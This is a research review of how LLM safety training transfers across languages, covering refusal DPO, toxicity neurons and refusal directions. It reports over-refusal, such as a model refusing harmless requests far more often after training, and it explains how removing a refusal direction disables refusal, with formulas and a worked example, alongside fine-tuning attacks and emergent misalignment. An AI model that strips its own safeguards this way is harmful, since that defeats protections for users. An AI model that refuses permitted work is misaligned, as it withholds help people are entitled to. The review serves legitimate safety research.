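| Czech | 58.8 | 2.4 | 56.4 | 96 | 40.8 | 3.2 |
| Italian | 64.3 | 2.9 | 61.5 | 96 | 84.1 | 3.7 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 3.6 | 58.5 | 94 | 23.4 | 13.5 |
| German | 26.2 | 1.7 | 24.5 | 94 | 44.6 | 1.4 |
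| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 3.4 | 38.5 | 92 | 57.6 | 8.2 |
| French | 49.7 | 4.3 | 45.4 | 91 | 95.1 | 0.4 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 6.2 | 47.7 | 89 | 53.2 | 7.5 |

The languages rank in the same order by their fall in points as by their ASR before training. German, the closest relative of English in the table, gained least by this measure because it had the fewest harmful answers to remove. If a study measured transfer by the fall in points and found that some measure of distance predicted it, that distance might only explain why the starting rates differed.

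The share of harmful answers removed depends less on the starting point, and it is higher for Portuguese, Spanish and Polish than for German and French. This order doesn't match language family or resource level. The differences are small, though, since training in English removed at least 89% of harmful answers in every language.

The experiment's setup probably contributed to the low starting rate in German. A researcher reviewed 100 training examples per language. Each included an answer that DPO teaches the model to avoid, generated by the 70B model with its refusal direction removed. These answers were dangerous in 96 of the Polish examples and 93 of the English ones, but in only 57 of the German ones and 63 each of the French and Latvian ones. Either removing the refusal direction had less effect in those languages, or their requests were less likely to draw out a dangerous answer.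 Having fewer dangerous answers can't explain why Latvian was such a poor source, because French and German also had fewer and were among the best sources.

### Refusing by changing language

After being trained to refuse in English, the 8B model replied in Slovak to only 23% of Slovak requests and in Slovenian to 44% of Slovenian ones. It probably replied to the rest in English, the only language in which this copy was trained to refuse. A refusal in English still protects people from harm, but the model may have learned to switch to English to refuse, without becoming much more likely to refuse in Slovak.

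Results from the other source languages fit this explanation. The French-trained model, whose low ASRs make French look like an excellent source, answered only 8% of Slovak requests in Slovak and 3% of Slovenian requests in Slovenian. Its ASR in Slovak was 2%. The Italian-trained and Portuguese-trained models replied in Slovak to 79% and 71% of Slovak requests, and their ASRs in Slovak were 25% and 24%. Across the nine source languages other than Slovak and the two Baltic languages, the rank correlation between replying in Slovak and giving harmful answers to Slovak requests is 0.97, by this report's calculation.

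The correlation is strongest for Slovak requests. It is 0.63 for Slovenian requests, 0.53 for Czech and only 0.12 for Polish. The Lithuanian-trained model doesn't fit the pattern at all, because it replied in Slovak to only 5% of Slovak requests and still had an ASR of 12%. Switching language therefore explains part of some models' safety and little of others'.

The 70B model is a useful comparison because it nearly always replied in the language of the request. After training in English, its ASR was 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, far higher than the 8B model's. The rates were only 3.2% in Czech and 2.1% in Polish, so the problem wasn't common to all Slavic languages. Czech and Slovak are so close that speakers of one usually understand the other, so distance from English can't explain why the Slovak rate was four times the Czech rate. The difference might come from how much Slovak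 was in the model's training data or from how the model represented Slovak internally.

The 8B model may also have become too bad at writing to produce harmful answers. Krasnodębska and colleagues gave the models short everyday tasks, such as writing a polite request, and had another model score the results from 1 to 5. In the six low-resource languages, the English-trained 8B model averaged 1.1 for correctness, while Meta's released model averaged 2.7. The published tables may contain copying errors, because whole columns of fluency and correctness scores are identical. But if the low score is right, some of the model's apparent safety in Latvian or Slovak comes from being unable to do what users ask. Its scores on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge but lost the ability to write suitable answers.

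### More languages or more data

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained models on several languages at once. They conclude that training on equal amounts of data in all 12 languages gave the lowest ASR at both model sizes, but their averages support this only for the 70B model.

| Training data | Answer pairs | 8B average ASR (%) | 70B average ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
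| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

At 8B, training on English alone worked better than training on all 12 languages, despite using a twelfth of the data. At 70B, adding languages clearly helped, and the ASR in Slovenian fell from 19.8% with English only to 1.5% with all 12. Each added language also brought more examples, so the experiment can't show whether the larger model needed Slovenian examples specifically or just more examples in any language. It may have needed Slovenian, because the model trained on the six high-resource languages still had an ASR of 11.1% in Slovenian, with six times as much data as the English-only model but none in Slovenian.

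### Reviving refusal or teaching it

If DPO only restored refusals Llama had learned earlier, English might have an unfair advantage as a source. If Meta's original safety training was mostly in English, English examples would be the most direct way to restore the behaviour, which would then extend to every language the original training had affected. Refusal might transfer less well from English in a model with no previous safety training.

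The 8B starting model was NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a community model that may differ from Meta's release in more than its missing refusals. Comparing its attack success rate after training with that of Meta's model therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the new training.

RefusEU also contains no harmless requests, so nothing in the training penalises a model for refusing everything. A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero in every language, which would look like perfect transfer. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested knowledge, fluency and correctness, but not how often the models refused harmless requests.

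The improvement also appeared on requests that didn't come from the generator used to produce the training data. On RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic output, English training lowered the 8B model's average ASR across the 12 languages from 18.1% to 1.0%.

### When English training fails in Italian

In *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) used supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe answers to train small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Training in English sometimes failed to improve safety in Italian and made some models worse, even though Italian has plenty of text and belongs to the same large language family as English. Adding Italian examples did not reliably fix this, because bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Instructions in the prompt were generally more effective.

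In RefusEU, by contrast, English DPO removed 96% of harmful answers in Italian. Both studies use the same language pair, so typological distance, family relationship and resource level can't explain the difference. The studies do differ in their models, training methods and safety measures. Only DPO trains on bad answers to avoid, which may affect how broadly the training generalizes. Internal similarity could also vary between these models, but Wu and Brandao found inconsistent effects even with the same training method, so a forecast for one model may not hold for another.

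### Sixteen languages left out of training

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested transfer to a much wider range of languages. They built the MSafeTemp dataset by turning harmful requests into templates with blanks, translating the templates, and filling the blanks with harmful or harmless content. Training on the harmless versions teaches a model not to refuse a request just because it sounds suspicious, which RefusEU doesn't do.

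The training set covers English and 43 other languages. The researchers fine-tuned finished models on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers and general instructions, then applied DPO to each model's own answers. They tested the resulting models on HarmBench requests translated into all 43 languages and 16 others not in the safety data.

| Model | ASR in the 43 training languages, before → after (%) | ASR in the 16 other languages, before → after (%) | Harmless requests refused, before → after (%) |
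|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 | 10.3 → 6.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 | 2.7 → 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 | 4.5 → 5.3 |

The 16 languages outside the training set gained nearly as much as those in it. The evidence is clearest for Llama, because its attack success rate fell by the same proportion in both groups and it refused only slightly more harmless requests. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests than before, but Olmo refused seven times as many, so some of Olmo's improvement came from refusing more requests of all kinds. The true rates of unnecessary refusal are probably lower than the measured ones, since human experts agreed with the "harmless" label for only 65% of the prompts that had it.

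Many of the 16 left-out languages have a close relative in the training set, such as Portuguese for Galician or Croatian for Bosnian. Basque and Georgian don't, but their ASR in Apertus still fell from 13.7% to 1.7% and 1.3% respectively, about as far as in a typical training language. Having a relative in the training set also doesn't guarantee a large drop. Zulu is a Bantu language like Swahili, which was in the training set, but its ASR in Apertus fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. The only other language with an unusually small drop was Hausa, from 11.1% to 6.9%. Without Zulu and Hausa, the average ASR for the left-out languages would be 1.4%, close to the 1.1% for the training languages.

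The small amount of digital text in Zulu and Hausa doesn't explain these results on its own. The same training reduced the attack success rate in Zulu from 26.9% to 6.4% in Llama and from 16.7% to 3.2% in Olmo. Family relationship and the amount of Zulu on the web are the same for all three models, so the difference must come from the models, for example from how much Zulu was in each model's training data or how well the model connected Zulu to other languages. Internal similarity could in principle predict this kind of variation, though Neuwinger and colleagues didn't measure it.

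Safety training in a language did not always reduce ASR in that language. Olmo was trained on Amharic safety examples, but its ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. Before the training, Olmo may have written Amharic too poorly to give useful answers to harmful requests, and the training may have improved its Amharic more than its tendency to refuse.

The models were trained on 44 languages at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped Basque or Georgian, or whether English alone would have been enough. Neuwinger and colleagues also used the MultiJail requests to test a public model trained on RefusEU. It gave almost no harmful answers in any language, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, in which the released Llama 3.1 8B had an average ASR of 4.3%. None of the three is in RefusEU, so the training seems to have transferred to languages from well outside Europe. The model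 may also have learned to refuse nearly everything, which MultiJail can't test because all its requests are harmful.

### When training makes a model less safe

Training can spread harm as well as safety between languages. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that harmful training in one language weakened a model's safety in others.

Even harmless training can change how safely a model behaves. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 requests and answers unrelated to safety and translate them from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time, then tested each resulting model with 440 harmful requests in English and in the language it was trained on. The effects on safety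 differed widely between languages, even though the translations had the same meaning.

After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English, the same model generally complied with fewer harmful requests after training in another language. Llama 3.2 3B complied with more harmful requests in English regardless of the training language, but its compliance in the training language itself rose only when that language was English, Spanish, Portuguese or Hindi. Training can thus make a model safer in one language and less safe in another, and the pattern differs between models.

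Safety training in Latvian exposes a model to Latvian text as well as to refusals, and the results from Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the text alone could change how safe the model is. This might explain some of the differences between source languages in RefusEU. Testing this would require a second set of models trained on harmless material in the same 12 languages, which Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't have.

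Hawkins and colleagues also measured how far training moved the models' hidden states. Training in languages other than English often moved them less than training in English did, but a small movement didn't mean a small change in safety. Small movements were associated with more compliance in the Llama models and with less in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B. The size of an internal change predicts its effect poorly unless researchers also know its direction.

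*Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tested how training a model on harmful English text affects its behaviour in other languages. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. After this training, Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, behaved badly in all eight languages tested (English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba), but to different degrees. The model seemed to have a shared internal direction for misalignment, and the bad behaviour spread most strongly to languages whose internal representations overlapped most with that direction.

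Of the experiments that train a model in one language and test its safety in others, this one comes closest to linking the result to an internal measure. However, it covers only harmful training and seven target languages. Researchers normally find a misalignment direction by comparing misaligned behaviour with ordinary behaviour, which requires a model that is already misaligned. If the direction was found this way, the overlap can help explain where the harm spread, but it can't predict this before training, whereas a measure of similarity between two languages could.

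## Does internal similarity predict how far harmlessness training carries?

Internal similarity predicted how well harmlessness training transferred fairly accurately in the one study that tested it directly. Li and colleagues trained models on English examples and found that toxicity fell most in the languages the models represented most like English. But the study dates from 2024 and used small models, and its results can't separate the effect of internal similarity from the effects of language family or the amount of training text.

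### English training in six models

Li and colleagues trained six models on the same set of pairs of toxic and non-toxic English text. The models were released between 2022 and 2024, and none has more than 8 billion parameters. They then tested each model in 17 languages on RTP-LX, which has about 1,000 prompts per language. The Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

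The researchers reported two main measures of toxicity. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. The percentage falls in this table are calculated from the published scores. The last column gives the correlation, across languages, between retrieval accuracy with English and percentage fall.

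| Model | Toxicity probability, before → after (%) | Expected maximum toxicity, before → after | Fall in expected maximum (%) | Correlation with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 46.8 → 3.9 | 0.502 → 0.157 | 69 | 0.73 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 45.6 → 6.3 | 0.493 → 0.185 | 62 | 0.59 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 49.2 → 14.5 | 0.517 → 0.269 | 48 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 55.5 → 21.4 | 0.557 → 0.314 | 44 | 0.78 |
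| Llama 3 8B | 64.2 → 20.1 | 0.613 → 0.298 | 51 | Not reported |
| Aya-23 8B | 56.8 → 23.2 | 0.559 → 0.303 | 46 | Not reported |

Toxicity fell less in the larger models, probably because of how Li and colleagues trained them. They trained every parameter in the smaller models but less than 2% of the parameters in the larger ones. When they tried both methods on BLOOM 1.7B, the model stayed more toxic after partial training than after full training.

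mGPT had no earlier safety training, so English DPO can't simply have revived an old habit, as it may have done in the RefusEU experiments. The training did make mGPT's text somewhat less natural by an automatic measure. Some of that is to be expected, because about 40% of the prompts contain toxic words, and a polite continuation of an insult is unusual.

### How sentence retrieval became a predictor

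To measure similarity, Li and colleagues took 200 toxic prompts that RTP-LX has in every language and ran them through the model. At each layer, they measured how often the English vector closest to a prompt's vector belonged to that prompt's translation. They then averaged these rates over all the layers.

The average doesn't show where in the model the languages match. Suppose that for one language, 190 of 200 prompts are matched to their translations in half of the layers, but only 60 are in the other half. Its score is 62.5%, the same as for a language with 125 matches in every layer. If only some layers matter for toxicity, the two languages could respond very differently to training.

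In mGPT, retrieval accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity, so it accounts for about 54% of the variation in that fall between languages. In the other three models with a reported correlation, it accounts for between 35% and 61%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 languages besides English. The 95% confidence interval for the mGPT correlation runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Li and colleagues report a p-value below 0.01 for all four correlations, but the usual two-sided test gives between 0.01 and 0.02 for the weakest one.

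They also calculated the correlations from the same languages they were trying to explain. They didn't predict the result for a language they had left out, which a developer would need to do.

### Neurons that promote toxic words in many languages

The researchers had a reason to expect this correlation. In each layer, a neuron compares the current hidden state x with a fixed pattern k, called its key vector. If they match, the neuron adds another fixed vector v, its value vector, to the hidden state:

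activation = g(k · x)

change to the hidden state = activation × v

The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Some value vectors make toxic words more likely.

If a hypothetical neuron has the key vector k = (3, 1) and an insulting English prompt has the hidden state x = (2, 1), then k · x is 7. A Spanish translation at (2, 0) gives 6, and a Korean one at (0, 1) gives 1. If English training makes the neuron stop responding to such prompts, Spanish output should improve almost as much as English. Korean output should improve less, because this neuron never contributed much to its toxicity.

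Li and colleagues looked for such neurons in mGPT by training a classifier to recognise toxic English comments. They then selected the 100 neurons, out of 196,608 in the model, whose value vectors were most similar to the direction the classifier had learned. English prompts activated 36 of these 100. One of the 36 promotes words about sex in languages including English, Spanish, Russian and Italian. The researchers could not identify a toxic theme for at least 12 of the 36.

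Artificially lowering the activation of all 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The neurons also became less active in every language after English DPO. These results show that the neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO reduces toxicity mainly through them.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that second claim in four other models, using English prompts. They copied the toxic neurons' post-DPO activations into the original model and left its other neurons unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The rest came from small changes spread across nearly all the neurons. Slightly more than half of those neurons contributed less to toxicity than before, and the others contributed more.

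If the same is true of mGPT, the 36 neurons explain too little. Retrieval accuracy could still be a good predictor, perhaps for a better reason. When training makes small changes throughout a model, its effect on another language should depend on how similar the two languages' hidden states are overall, and retrieval accuracy is closer to a measure of that than of overlap among a few neurons. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) also goes beyond individual neurons, describing toxicity as a small set of directions that many layers share.

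### What else could explain the correlation

The languages with the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest reductions in mGPT were Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French. All seven are Romance or Germanic languages that use the Latin alphabet and share many words with English. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions and the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Two clusters like these can produce a strong correlation even if retrieval accuracy doesn't predict the size of the reduction within either one.

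Li and colleagues didn't include internal similarity, family relationship and amount of text in the same analysis, and doing so could change the result considerably. For example, if amount of text had a correlation of 0.8 with retrieval accuracy and 0.7 with the fall in toxicity, accounting for it would reduce the correlation between retrieval accuracy and the fall in toxicity from 0.73 to about 0.4.

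Neither rival explanation accounts for every result. Czech is Indo-European and uses the Latin alphabet, but mGPT's toxicity fell by a smaller percentage in Czech than in Chinese or Indonesian, which are unrelated to English. The amount of training text explains this better than language family does. BLOOM's developers deliberately included Arabic and Hindi text but no German, Dutch or Swedish, yet Li and colleagues describe the Germanic languages as among the best aligned and most improved in BLOOM too. Family, script and shared vocabulary explain that better than the amount of text, unless the training data accidentally included a lot of German.

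An internal measure could account for both cases, because it reflects whatever made two languages similar in a particular model. This is the study's best argument for such a measure, but it depends on a general description of the BLOOM results, not on a statistical test. Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, also list representation alignment and resource availability as influences on transfer, without separating them.

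None of the 17 languages is truly low-resource, because the Perspective API doesn't cover such languages. The correlation therefore provides little evidence about languages like Hausa or Tajik, where developers most need a forecast. Li and colleagues also didn't check how much training reduced culture-specific toxicity.

### When training fails in its own language

The closest later study is *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (Beniwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025). It used supervised fine-tuning on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time, with no toxic examples to avoid. This table shows the drop in average toxicity score across seven test languages, in points out of 100. A negative number means the model became more toxic.

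| Training language | Aya Expanse 8B | BLOOM 7.1B | mT5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 0.1 | 14.7 |
| Spanish | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 |
| German | 9.3 | 7.1 | 14.6 |
| Russian | 0.5 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Arabic | 2.3 | 2.8 | 14.2 |
| Hindi | −9.6 | −3.6 | 14.9 |
| Chinese | −8.2 | 5.3 | 14.6 |

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to similar scripts and to each language's share of the pretraining data. English doesn't fit this explanation well, since it usually has the largest share but was among the weaker training languages in two of the three models. In mT5-large, the training language made almost no difference, so similarity between languages can't have mattered much.

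English training made Aya Expanse slightly more toxic in English and raised BLOOM's English score by 12.4 points. There was no improvement to carry over to other languages, so the poor results for English aren't really failures of transfer. Li and colleagues had used the same BLOOM model, and their English DPO cut its average toxicity across languages from 0.139 to 0.054. The prompts differ, but BLOOM's internal similarity before training was the same in both studies. Similarity can only predict transfer if the training first works in the source language.

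Beniwal and colleagues plotted the distances between languages inside the models but didn't test whether those distances predicted the results. Searches turned up no replication of the retrieval result on newer models and no test of whether it holds for refusal training.

### Why toxicity may be easier to change than refusal

A model can become less toxic by making certain words less likely. It doesn't have to understand what the user wants, because any harmless continuation will do. But a harmful request may contain no offensive words. To refuse it, the model has to recognise the request's purpose, connect that to refusing and then write a refusal, and transfer can fail at any of these steps. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) suggests that the second step is often the one that fails, because harm remains detectable in the hidden states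 for many languages in which models rarely refuse.

Toxicity scoring also captures smaller improvements than refusal scoring does. If a continuation becomes slightly less abusive, its toxicity score falls, but a model that comes slightly closer to refusing a request but still answers it counts as a failure.

However, it isn't clear that refusal transfers worse when researchers train it the same way. English DPO removed at least 89% of harmful answers in every RefusEU language. But Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone doesn't ensure safety in other languages.

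In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) got less consistent results when they used supervised fine-tuning to train a small set of neurons on English refusals. The average attack success rate across seven languages fell from 30.2% to 7.2% in Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 7.8% to 42.9% in Gemma 2 9B. Training methods may therefore partly explain the difference between the toxicity and refusal results. To settle this, someone would have to train the same model for both tasks with the same method and test it in the same languages.

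### Amplifying English safety neurons

Other researchers have looked for neurons involved in refusal and asked how many of them different languages share. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) define a safety neuron as one that responds much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. They found these neurons separately for each of eight languages.

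Liang and colleagues then amplified the English safety neurons by multiplying their activations by a number greater than 1 while the model ran. This made harmful answers less common in several languages, but the size of the reduction varied widely. To explain the differences, they used the Jaccard index to measure how much each pair of languages' safety neurons overlapped. Overlap was higher among high-resource languages than among low-resource languages or between the two groups. They conclude that amplification works in languages that already use the English neurons, and mostly strengthens the wrong pattern in those that don't.

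This is plausible, but they didn't calculate whether overlap predicted the benefit in each language. Amplification also involves no safety training, so it is closer to direction transfer than to training transfer.

Another problem with the Jaccard index is that it depends on how many safety neurons each language has. If English has 100 and Bengali has 40, the index is only 0.4 even when all 40 are shared. A low score can therefore mean either that a language uses different neurons for safety or that few neurons respond to harm in that language.

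### Editing the weights instead

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to change the model's weights so that harmful prompts in other languages activate the safety neurons as English ones do. They choose the change ΔW that minimises this quantity:

‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X_harm contains the hidden states for harmful prompts in the other languages, and D is the gap between the activations they produce and those for English prompts. The first term is small when the change closes that gap. The second penalises any effect on harmless prompts, whose hidden states are in X_safe, and the third penalises large changes. The coefficients γ and λ set the strength of the penalties.

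Suppose there is one neuron with one weight, a harmful prompt has the value 2, a harmless prompt has the value 1, the gap is 4, and γ and λ are both 1. Closing the gap completely would require changing the weight by 2. The formula gives a change of 1.33, which closes two-thirds of the gap and disturbs the harmless prompt less. A formula also gives the weight changes for a full-sized model directly, so the method needs no gradual training.

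The table shows how many of 313 harmful requests got an unsafe answer before and after the edit.

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 → 0 | 6 → 4 | 16 → 3 |
| Chinese | 61 → 27 | 9 → 3 | 12 → 5 |
| Vietnamese | 31 → 4 | 10 → 2 | 21 → 6 |
| Japanese | 149 → 81 | 79 → 34 | 39 → 9 |
| Thai | 69 → 30 | 22 → 4 | 27 → 12 |
| Indonesian | 104 → 38 | 19 → 5 | 21 → 6 |
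| Bengali | 179 → 144 | 110 → 65 | 98 → 60 |
| Hebrew | 109 → 115 | 39 → 46 | 48 → 24 |

The edit sometimes removed more unsafe answers in low-resource languages, where Liang and colleagues describe the gains as particularly large, but it didn't remove a larger share of them. In Qwen2.5 7B, it removed 39% of unsafe answers in Bengali and 77% in Japanese. In Hebrew, it halved unsafe answers in Qwen but slightly increased them in both Llama models. As with Zulu in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the difference must come from the models, but Liang and colleagues don't report Hebrew's overlap with English for each model.

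One of their checks weakens the explanation based on overlap. When they replaced their safety neurons in Llama 3.2 1B with a set chosen by a different method, the edit worked slightly better, with an average ASR of 14.9% instead of 17.5%. If different sets of neurons work about equally well, the overlap between two languages in one set may not matter much.

### Does overlap track baseline safety?

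Zhang, Xie and colleagues looked for safety neurons in a different part of the model, the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens. They counted how many of these neurons each of six languages shared with English in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Languages that shared more had a lower ASR. This suggests that overlap with English matters for baseline safety, but they didn't measure whether overlap predicts the effect of new training. They give no correlation coefficient because they consider the relationship non-linear.

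Switching off the shared neurons raised Llama's average ASR in languages other than English from 34.3% to 40.7% on one test, while switching off random neurons had almost no effect. So the shared neurons contribute to safety. But switching off all of each language's safety neurons raised the ASR much more, from 30.2% to 67.0% in an average that includes English. Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the two effects as comparable, which these numbers don't support. Much of each language's safety seems to depend on neurons outside the shared set.

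Overlap also depends on the layer and the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) compared internal features related to harm and found that languages shared almost none in early layers and the most in middle layers. The features were most strongly connected to safety in late layers, where sharing in Llama was low again, with a Jaccard index of at most 0.081 for harmful content. In Qwen, the index for Arabic and Russian reached 0.515. A single overlap score for a whole model could therefore come mostly from layers that have little influence on whether the model refuses.

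## Is refusal represented in the same way in every language?

A model represents refusal in much the same way in all the languages in which it already refuses most harmful requests. The refusal directions of those languages are nearly parallel, and a direction from one works in the others. Low-resource languages in which the model seldom refuses don't fit this pattern. The English direction usually still has an effect in them, but their own directions do little in English.

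### From average hidden states to a direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction in the hidden states largely controls whether open chat models refuse English requests. Researchers compute it from hidden states recorded at one layer, near the end of each prompt. If μ_harm and μ_safe are the averages for harmful and harmless prompts, the refusal direction is:

r = μ_harm − μ_safe

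Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length 1. The product r̂·x measures how far a hidden state x lies along the direction. Two interventions then test whether the direction affects behaviour or merely accompanies it:

removing: x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

adding: x′ = x + αr

The number α sets how strongly the direction is added.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and English prompts average (5, 3) when harmful and (1, 0) when harmless. The refusal direction is the difference, (4, 3). Its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.8, 0.6). A harmful prompt at (6, 2) lies 6 units along this direction, because 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6. Removing the direction moves the prompt to (1.2, −1.6), which lies 0 units along it. Adding the direction with α = 1 moves an average harmless prompt from (1, 0) to (5, 3), the average for harmful prompts.

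Another language might have the direction (−3, 4), which is at right angles to the English direction (their cosine is 0). Adding the English direction to a prompt in this language still moves the prompt 5 units along the English direction, and if later layers respond to that movement, the model will refuse. The English direction can therefore cause refusal in a language whose own direction is different, so a language's direction and its response to the English direction are separate measurements.

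Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. Ifebi and colleagues describe work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) in which families of directions could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks refusal directions into smaller components to find which ones different kinds of refusal share.

### Fourteen languages

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PolyRefuse, a dataset of English prompts and their machine translations into 13 other languages. For each language, the study used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute directions, and 572 other harmful prompts to test them. A classifier judged the answers after they were translated back into English. The reported compliance rates count every answer that isn't a refusal, so they are higher than attack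 success rates, which leave out useless answers.

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in every language and in every model tested, from the Yi, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Removing directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance close to or above 90% in nearly every language. Adding a direction lowered compliance. In Gemma 2 9B, adding the English direction brought it down to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions had similar effects. The direction therefore doesn't have to come from English, at least when the models refuse reliably in the source language.

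The directions were also nearly parallel. In Llama 3.1 8B, their cosine similarities were highest around the layer from which the researchers took the source language's direction.

The exception was Yoruba, where adding the English direction in Gemma cut compliance only from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when the two kinds of prompt form compact groups that are far apart.

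| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance (%) | Llama: silhouette | Qwen2.5 7B: compliance (%) | Qwen: silhouette | Gemma 2 9B: compliance (%) | Gemma: silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5 | 0.22 | 13.5 | 0.24 | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 0.23 | 14.9 | 0.20 | 3.1 | 0.28 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 0.24 | 21.0 | 0.21 | 4.5 | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 0.32 | 74.0 | 0.29 | 56.6 | 0.23 |

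The explanation fits Gemma, but in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has the second-best separation of the five languages and by far the worst compliance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight group, which raises the separation score even if the group is close to the harmless prompts. A more direct test is needed to show whether a model still detects the harm in prompts it fails to refuse.

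"Universal" is a stronger word than the study's evidence supports, for two reasons. First, before computing each direction, the researchers discarded harmful prompts that the model showed no sign of refusing. Each direction therefore comes from cases where refusal already worked, which favours agreement between languages. Second, the study used finished models, so the parallel directions could come from safety training in several languages rather than in English alone.

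### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova considers Yoruba the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 in PolyRefuse. She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, the model complied with 87.9% of harmful prompts in Bashkir, nearly as many as in Tajik.

These high starting rates make raw results misleading. If compliance in Tajik rises from 92% to 99%, the change is only 7 points, but it could not have been more than 8. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the rise by the room that was left:

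corrected effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A value of 1 means the model stopped refusing entirely, and 0 means nothing changed. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance on the Yoruba prompts from 57% to 87%, which gives a value of 0.70.

The table shows compliance in percent after the removal of each direction. The corrected effects, in brackets, follow from her published rates.

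| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 (1.00) | 99.8 (1.00) | 97.7 (0.81) | 99.1 (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2 (0.93) | 95.5 (0.94) | 89.5 (0.13) | 96.5 (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9 (0.01) | 43.9 (0.25) | 72.2 (−1.30) | 84.6 (−0.91) |
| Tajik | 33.2 (0.30) | 71.9 (0.63) | 88.6 (0.06) | 92.0 (0.00) |

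Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian prompts from 25% to 72%, far more than chance could explain. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably change refusal in any language, including their own, is therefore too strong for Belarusian prompts. It does hold for Bashkir and Tajik prompts.

The correction also exaggerates small changes near the ceiling. One percentage point of compliance corresponds to about 0.01 after correction for English prompts but more than 0.12 for Tajik ones. The −1.30 for Bashkir represents a fall of only 16 points. The 95% confidence interval for the Belarusian direction's effect runs from about 0.36 to 0.74 on Tajik prompts and includes zero on Bashkir prompts.

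Removing the Bashkir direction makes the model refuse more often in Bashkir. The most likely reason is that the direction is mostly noise. The model complies with 88% of harmful prompts, so there are few examples of refusal, and the difference between its average hidden states may reflect something other than refusal, such as the topics of the prompts.

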